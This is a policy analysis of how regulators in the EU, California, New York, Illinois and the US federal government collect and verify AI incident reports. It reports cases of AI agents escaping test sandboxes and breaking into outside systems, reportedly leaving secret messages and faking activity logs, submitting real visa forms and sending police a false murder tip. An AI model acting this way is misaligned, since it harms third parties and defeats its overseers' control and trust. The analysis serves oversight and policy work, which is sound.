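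Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, since the one incident it reported appears to be the worst of those known. That is plausible, but OpenAI might instead have failed to notice what its agents were doing, or the researchers might be mistaken. A missing report doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The AI Office knew enough to ask about RubyGems only because outsiders had investigated it.

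### Developers that signed and developers that did not

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that calls for model reports. Meta did not sign.

| Duty | Signed the safety chapter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
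| Notification and technical documentation | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment | Standard model report | Other adequate evidence, such as a comparison of its measures with the Code's |
| Serious incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Requests from the AI Office | Fewer expected | More expected, and in more detail |

According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, a company outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less about how the company complies. No public figures show whether Meta has received more requests.

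The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the guidelines still promise signatories more trust. Some of that trust is reasonable, since a detailed report leaves fewer questions to ask. But by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, reports that disclose no problems need the most checking, and a signatory can file such a report as easily as any other developer.

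### Powers and staff

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. Christoph describes these powers as escalating steps, starting with a request for information. If the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to source code. The AI Office can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

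The detailed rules for such evaluations entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that a March draft covered access to source code, model weights and computing infrastructure. Earlier in 2026 the AI Office could only request access, and The Next Web writes that it struggled to get it for some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

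The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. A 1 percent chance of such a fine would have an expected cost of more than €90 million, which is more than many awkward disclosures would cost. But the Commission would first have to notice that a report is false, and it may well impose much less than the maximum.

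The Digital Omnibus kept the reporting duties for models and gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot, and for AI built into very large online platforms. When supervising these systems, the Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers cover the rules for AI systems but not the model reports, and most leading developers do their main work outside the EU, in the United States. To check a model report, officials still depend on documents and their own tests.

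The AI Office has few staff to handle notifications and model reports. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. None of these figures shows how many are engineers or researchers. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on annual budget negotiations.

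### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

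The Commission did not send the requests to every developer, because it had already been talking closely with some. Companies are legally required to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission can fine them for not answering only after a second request. A developer could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It could easily check for completeness because the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Many had published only sketchy summaries or none.

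The Commission's language became sharper in September, when a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen again described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics match those of the August requests, so these may be the same ones. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

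OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One possible argument that it doesn't is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the incident reports had not given officials a reliable count. The filings and voluntary disclosures have so far led mainly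 to further questions, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has yet fined a developer for breaching its duties, ordered a model's withdrawal or completed a compulsory evaluation of one.

### Burden, secrecy and self-assessment

In July 2025 Google's Kent Walker announced that the company would sign the Code, but worried that it could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and its representative Joel Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. When enforcement later began, OpenAI stressed its collaboration with the Commission and Google stressed its commitment to the rules, according to The Next Web.

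The objection about burden is partly right. The Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, which is a long time in this industry. A developer can reduce the delay by letting them work alongside its own testers. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Much of the remaining paperwork consists of things a company would write down anyway, as Belfield argues of reports on training runs generally.

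The tradeoff over secrecy is harder, because confidentiality protects the reports but also keeps them from people who could find mistakes in them. The Act binds officials to confidentiality, but a thief would still value a collection of unredacted reports from nearly every leading developer. The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The legislators who wrote the law had not learned of the attack through OpenAI's filing to the AI Office.

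Critics of the regime mostly worry that developers assess their own risks. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil-society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission can answer that employees have a confidential whistleblower channel and that officials may now test models themselves. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, but the developer engages them and initially judges whether a model is safe enough to do without them.

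The AI Office's 38 safety staff could not write their own risk assessment of every model. They could rerun a few tests from a small number of reports, chosen at random so that no developer could be sure of avoiding a check, but the law makes even this somewhat awkward. According to Christoph, officials may evaluate a model when the documents prove insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, so they might first have to explain what is wrong with a report that looks complete.

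## State reports in California, New York and Illinois

American developers that report to the AI Office in Brussels also have to report at home. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to test a model or enter a developer's offices, so they depend heavily on what developers report.

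### What California collects

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model but sells nothing therefore has only the lighter duties.

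| Document | Who files it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | At least one review a year; changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add a summary of risks | By release | Everyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Office of Emergency Services |
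| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government |

The safety framework explains how a company finds and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped from control.

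A company must follow its framework, but it also decides what the framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition may explain this better than SB 53 does, but the law allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

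The transparency report can be part of the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Every frontier developer has to list basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally.

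The confidential summaries partly fill that gap, which the European model reports also leave. Each one summarizes "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 doesn't say how thorough an assessment must be, so a company that does a cursory one will have little to summarize. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need the information. The law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't say they may do the same with the summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) criticized restrictions of this kind because the federal government would probably take the lead in a national security emergency.

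Developers don't have to tell California that a training run is about to start or how much compute it used, so the state has no list of runs to check filings against. SB 53 uses the threshold from Biden's order, and by Anthropic's count, most of the models it released in 2026 do not exceed it. Companies don't have to publish transparency reports on models below the threshold, and the law encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving those models.

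Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to file, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and not following its own framework. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable at the time. The law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents.

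Employees are one of the few checks on a false filing. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who noticed a falsified summary would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

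### The first year

Developers file through an online portal that members of the public can also use to report an incident, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES has not published a count of the filings. Its first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. SB 53 does not require a public report on the summaries of internal use.

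At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported.

The public documents were easier to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model was in that category but OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

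There seems to be no official finding on the dispute, and no public record of a proven violation of SB 53 by any company. The Midas Project could make its case because it had both OpenAI's promise and the report on the model. Nobody outside the government could do the same with a confidential summary. But OpenAI had written the promise itself, and it clarified what the promise meant in the same report that was supposed to show it had kept that promise.

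California has been adding expertise, though there is no public figure for how many Cal OES staff work on SB 53. Singer and colleagues note that Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February he was also building an AI accountability program, he told Reuters (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

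### The attack that California's law did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, KQED reports. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

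OpenAI announced its role on July 21. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and the law defines four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No; there was no known death or injury |
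| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No; the financial damage was limited |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but there was no known death or injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED writes that this exclusion covers the test OpenAI was running, but it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that the models had been deceptive, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

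More evidence came in late August, when an outside investigation described by Mission Local reported that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI. The remaining condition is that the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy because the actual harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. Cal OES could reasonably have decided either way, and Snow spoke before the log-faking became public.

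The condition is so vague that a company can easily conclude it has nothing to report. The definition also has a clearer gap, because a foreign intelligence service's theft of a leading model's weights would probably not be reportable if nobody was hurt.

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. Limiting the reports is sensible, since a small staff could miss an important one among hundreds of trivial ones. But an escaped model breaking into another company is not trivial, and OpenAI did report this attack to the AI Office in Brussels. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if they cause no harm. They point out that officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive, so deception should not be a condition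 for filing one.

Officials might not have learned much from a report under SB 53 anyway. The report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If OpenAI had discovered its models' role on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after its public announcement. Arnold and Llerena list what else an agency would want to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI noticed the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. They suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident.

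California cannot easily correct its definition of a critical safety incident. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three other definitions in SB 53, which determine the models and developers the law covers. Cal OES has no general power to rewrite the incident definition. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

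Bonta did not need an incident report to act against OpenAI. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

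Bonta could learn more from the subpoena than from any filing under SB 53. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew, even though the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May. With a subpoena, Bonta can obtain the internal messages that would answer that question. But he knew to investigate because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already disclosed the incident publicly. If a company kept an incident to itself, he would have no such disclosure to prompt an investigation.

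### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same template as SB 53. The Illinois law has definitions and thresholds close to those in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note, so the attack on Hugging Face raises the same doubts under each law.

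| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an ordinary critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The shorter deadline would help if officials had to warn other companies about an attack still under way, but it doesn't affect how quickly the developer notices an incident.

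From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor's report goes to a state agency and the state attorney general (Cooley, 2026). The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

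An auditor investigating the Midas Project's complaint could have used internal records instead of just comparing two public documents. The auditor could then have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the day of release and how its staff had understood the ambiguous wording. However, the audit tests a developer against promises it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework can pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

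It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Auditors have some time to learn before the requirement starts in 2028, but developers hire their own auditors, and the few qualified firms may depend on a handful of clients. In *Illinois Built Mandatory AI Safety Audits While Washington Builds Voluntary Frameworks*, Nair puts the fines in Illinois at $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

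### What developers should disclose about internal models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use but say little about what the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes contents for them. It focuses on models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems used to train new models. This includes models that are also available to the public.

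They divide the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A full report would state, for example, how long models work without human direction, who has access to them and how the company has tried to defeat its own monitoring. Because some of this is sensitive or expensive to produce, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
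- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Regular reports suit internal models better than reports tied to a release, because a company can give an internal model new work at any time. The last question is the easiest to check, because the answer is a number that a company's own records should support. A developer could answer the second question truthfully and still reveal almost nothing, for example by writing that the internal model is "somewhat stronger" at coding.

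Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead", because SB 53 also requires them to publish a framework. The framework and the reports create a written record that regulators can use against a company if its claims prove false.

The fine adds little to this argument, because a penalty this small rarely meets Kaplow and Shavell's condition for truthful reporting. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which would deter a lie that saved the company $50,000 but not one that saved it $5 million. Even certain detection would not deter the second lie. For the smallest company classed as large under SB 53, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The fine applies to each violation,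 so several false summaries would cost more, but the state would have to discover and prove each one.

Charnock and colleagues could make the better argument that a company may lose little by admitting a problem, because Cal OES can't delay a training run or a release and the summaries are confidential. If an employee exposed a lie, the company might also face lawsuits and lose customers, which could cost it much more than the fine. Bonta's suit makes that danger more credible, but it may also make companies more cautious about what they put in writing, since a frank summary could help the state build a case against them.

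The written record is most useful when a developer has made a specific statement that later events can contradict. It is much less useful when a developer leaves something out, and Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. A public framework also helps expose a false confidential summary only if someone with access to both compares them. Developers have fairly strong incentives to write short, vague summaries, though they may well have little incentive to lie outright.

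### Trust, verification and new powers

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the legislature passed SB 53. Singer and colleagues explain that a government that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

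This is a good reason to begin with reports, particularly when officials know much less than developers. But so far California relies on developers' reports more than it verifies them. Cal OES must review incident reports, yet SB 53 gives it no right to demand the underlying records or run its own tests. Singer and colleagues recognize part of this problem and say California should not stop at SB 53. They want the state to strengthen independent assessment and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

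The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports disclosure rules. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this view in one respect, because outsiders could challenge the model's release without the state first writing a rule about that kind of model. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that reporting laws can become outdated too. SB 53 left safety practices flexible but fixed the list of reportable incidents in the statute, and within eight months there was an event that officials plainly wanted to understand but that was not on the list.

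Governor Gavin Newsom responded with Executive Order N-9-26 in September 2026. He convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and asked them how dangerous models could be shut down. He also told agencies to carry out two new laws faster. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Illinois could find some of the auditors it will need through these laws.

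The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which appeared on November 18. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would report more kinds of incidents. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

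Baseline standards would make it harder for a company to pass an audit by promising little, and testing during training would cover models that are never released. Powers to shut down models and cap their use would give officials a way to act on alarming reports, but they would also discourage companies from filing them. A developer that now risks little by admitting that an internal model has evaded its monitoring could lose the use of that model. The current $1 million fine would rarely outweigh that loss, so California would need much larger penalties or outside testers able to find the problem themselves.

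## Incident reports to the US federal government in 2026

The federal government has no counterpart to California's incident rules. As Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out of a test and into someone else's systems. Federal officials still received such reports in 2026. Anthropic's report in October prompted the White House to declare incident reporting mandatory.

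### Visa applications and a false murder tip

A model Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic told the State Department on October 8. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that they had not compromised its systems.

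In another test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. It claimed to remember "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company wrote that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

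Anthropic described these and other cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It called the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year.

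The State Department and the police could check Anthropic's account because each had its own copy of what the model had submitted. They had held this evidence for weeks without knowing that an AI had produced it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute actions to AI agents, which would help outsiders recognise such evidence. When an incident stays inside a company, outsiders have no evidence of their own to check the company's account against.

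### Detection lag

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The email alerting the police went to spam, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, after a detection lag of 72 days, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police in early October and the public on October 9, 11 days after finding it. The company is still responsible for the detection lag, since its logs had contained the evidence from the first day.

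| Incident | Date of the event | Date Anthropic found it | Date Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | Early October to police, October 9 to the public |
| Visa applications | May and August | No public date | October 8 to the State Department |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |

The January break-in took longest to find, and Anthropic's first search for such cases missed it. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, found three break-ins, and disclosed them on July 30. But the AI agent it used to select the transcripts had missed a set from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found the January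 break-in there, the fourth in total, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. The July 30 disclosure had listed the three break-ins Anthropic knew of at the time, so an official who relied on it would have missed the fourth. Anthropic found the fourth only because it was preparing evidence for an outsider, which is a good argument for outside review even when a developer is honest.

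A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay between discovery and the report. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized for not sharing preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

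Members of Congress tried to find out whether Anthropic had missed earlier warnings. On August 10 they asked the company about such warnings, but it did not address the question in its reply. Rep. Casar's office later published a follow-up letter asking whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic leaving the test environments before July 23, whether the company had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer.

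### What the White House demanded

The Super Intelligence Force responded the day Anthropic published its account. In a statement to Axios, it told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and fix the damage, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan notes that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

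The following week the task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gives it until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a channel for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions) and other problems. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

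In mid-November the task force reportedly changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on an unnamed official, reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Officials thought that existing standards for taking action against companies might be outdated and discourage them from sharing information.

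| Text | What it calls for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, late September | Controls and audits by the companies that signed | A pledge, which Trump calls "morally binding" |
| Task force statement, October 9 | Immediate disclosure and repair | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| Guidance from three agencies, October 16 | Ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |
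| Task force advice, mid-November | Limits on regulatory liability | A recommendation to agencies, apparently unpublished |

None of these texts seems to let the government punish a company for not reporting an incident. A White House task force needs a statute to create a legal duty, and press accounts of the October 9 statement mention none. The Commerce Department could perhaps send a mandatory survey about incidents under the Defense Production Act, as it did about training runs in 2024. But the administration would have to defend a use of the Act that Republicans attacked under Biden.

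Companies may well comply anyway, because they want government contracts and good relations with the officials who will write any future rules. This gives them more reason to report incidents that are likely to become public than those that nobody outside would discover. There seems to be no public count of the reports companies have filed since October 9.

### Control incidents and near misses

A company told to report "incidents" needs to know what counts as one, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. The paper's working definition is an event that caused harm or could have caused it.

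The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a different approach in their October guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" by what the AI agent did. Three conditions have to hold:

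- The agent took significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker had directed.
- The actions compromised a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed that measure to limit the agent's task or to keep humans in charge.

An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify, although California officials decided that it did not meet their state's definition. The visa applications probably qualify too, as Hoefer argues, because the model left a practice environment and entered a live government process.

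The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so the company could say the model broke no explicit rule. But inventing evidence in a murder case surely went beyond the intended task, and the agencies' definition includes implicit limits. The company could also argue that one unread tip was not "significant". The agencies leave a common scale of severity to future work, so for now each developer judges the severity of its own model's incidents.

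The agencies define a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Michael's reporting channel is supposed to cover such attacks too. Officials could therefore learn little from that channel's reports alone about how often agents misbehave on their own, unless each report included who or what caused the event.

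A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, engineers might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet for a week, though no agent used the connection. The same mistake with another model could lead to a break-in. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in roughly this way. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

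GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory and explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses should be more common than accidents, so officials can learn from them which safeguards fail repeatedly before anyone is hurt. But the reports could overwhelm a small office. If every test run with an unintended internet connection counted separately, one configuration error could produce thousands of reports. Requiring one report for each underlying fault, with the number of affected runs, would make more sense.

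### The records a developer should keep

The agencies ask developers to do much more than notify the federal government. According to Hoefer, the main requests are that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agents did. Developers should then find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work.

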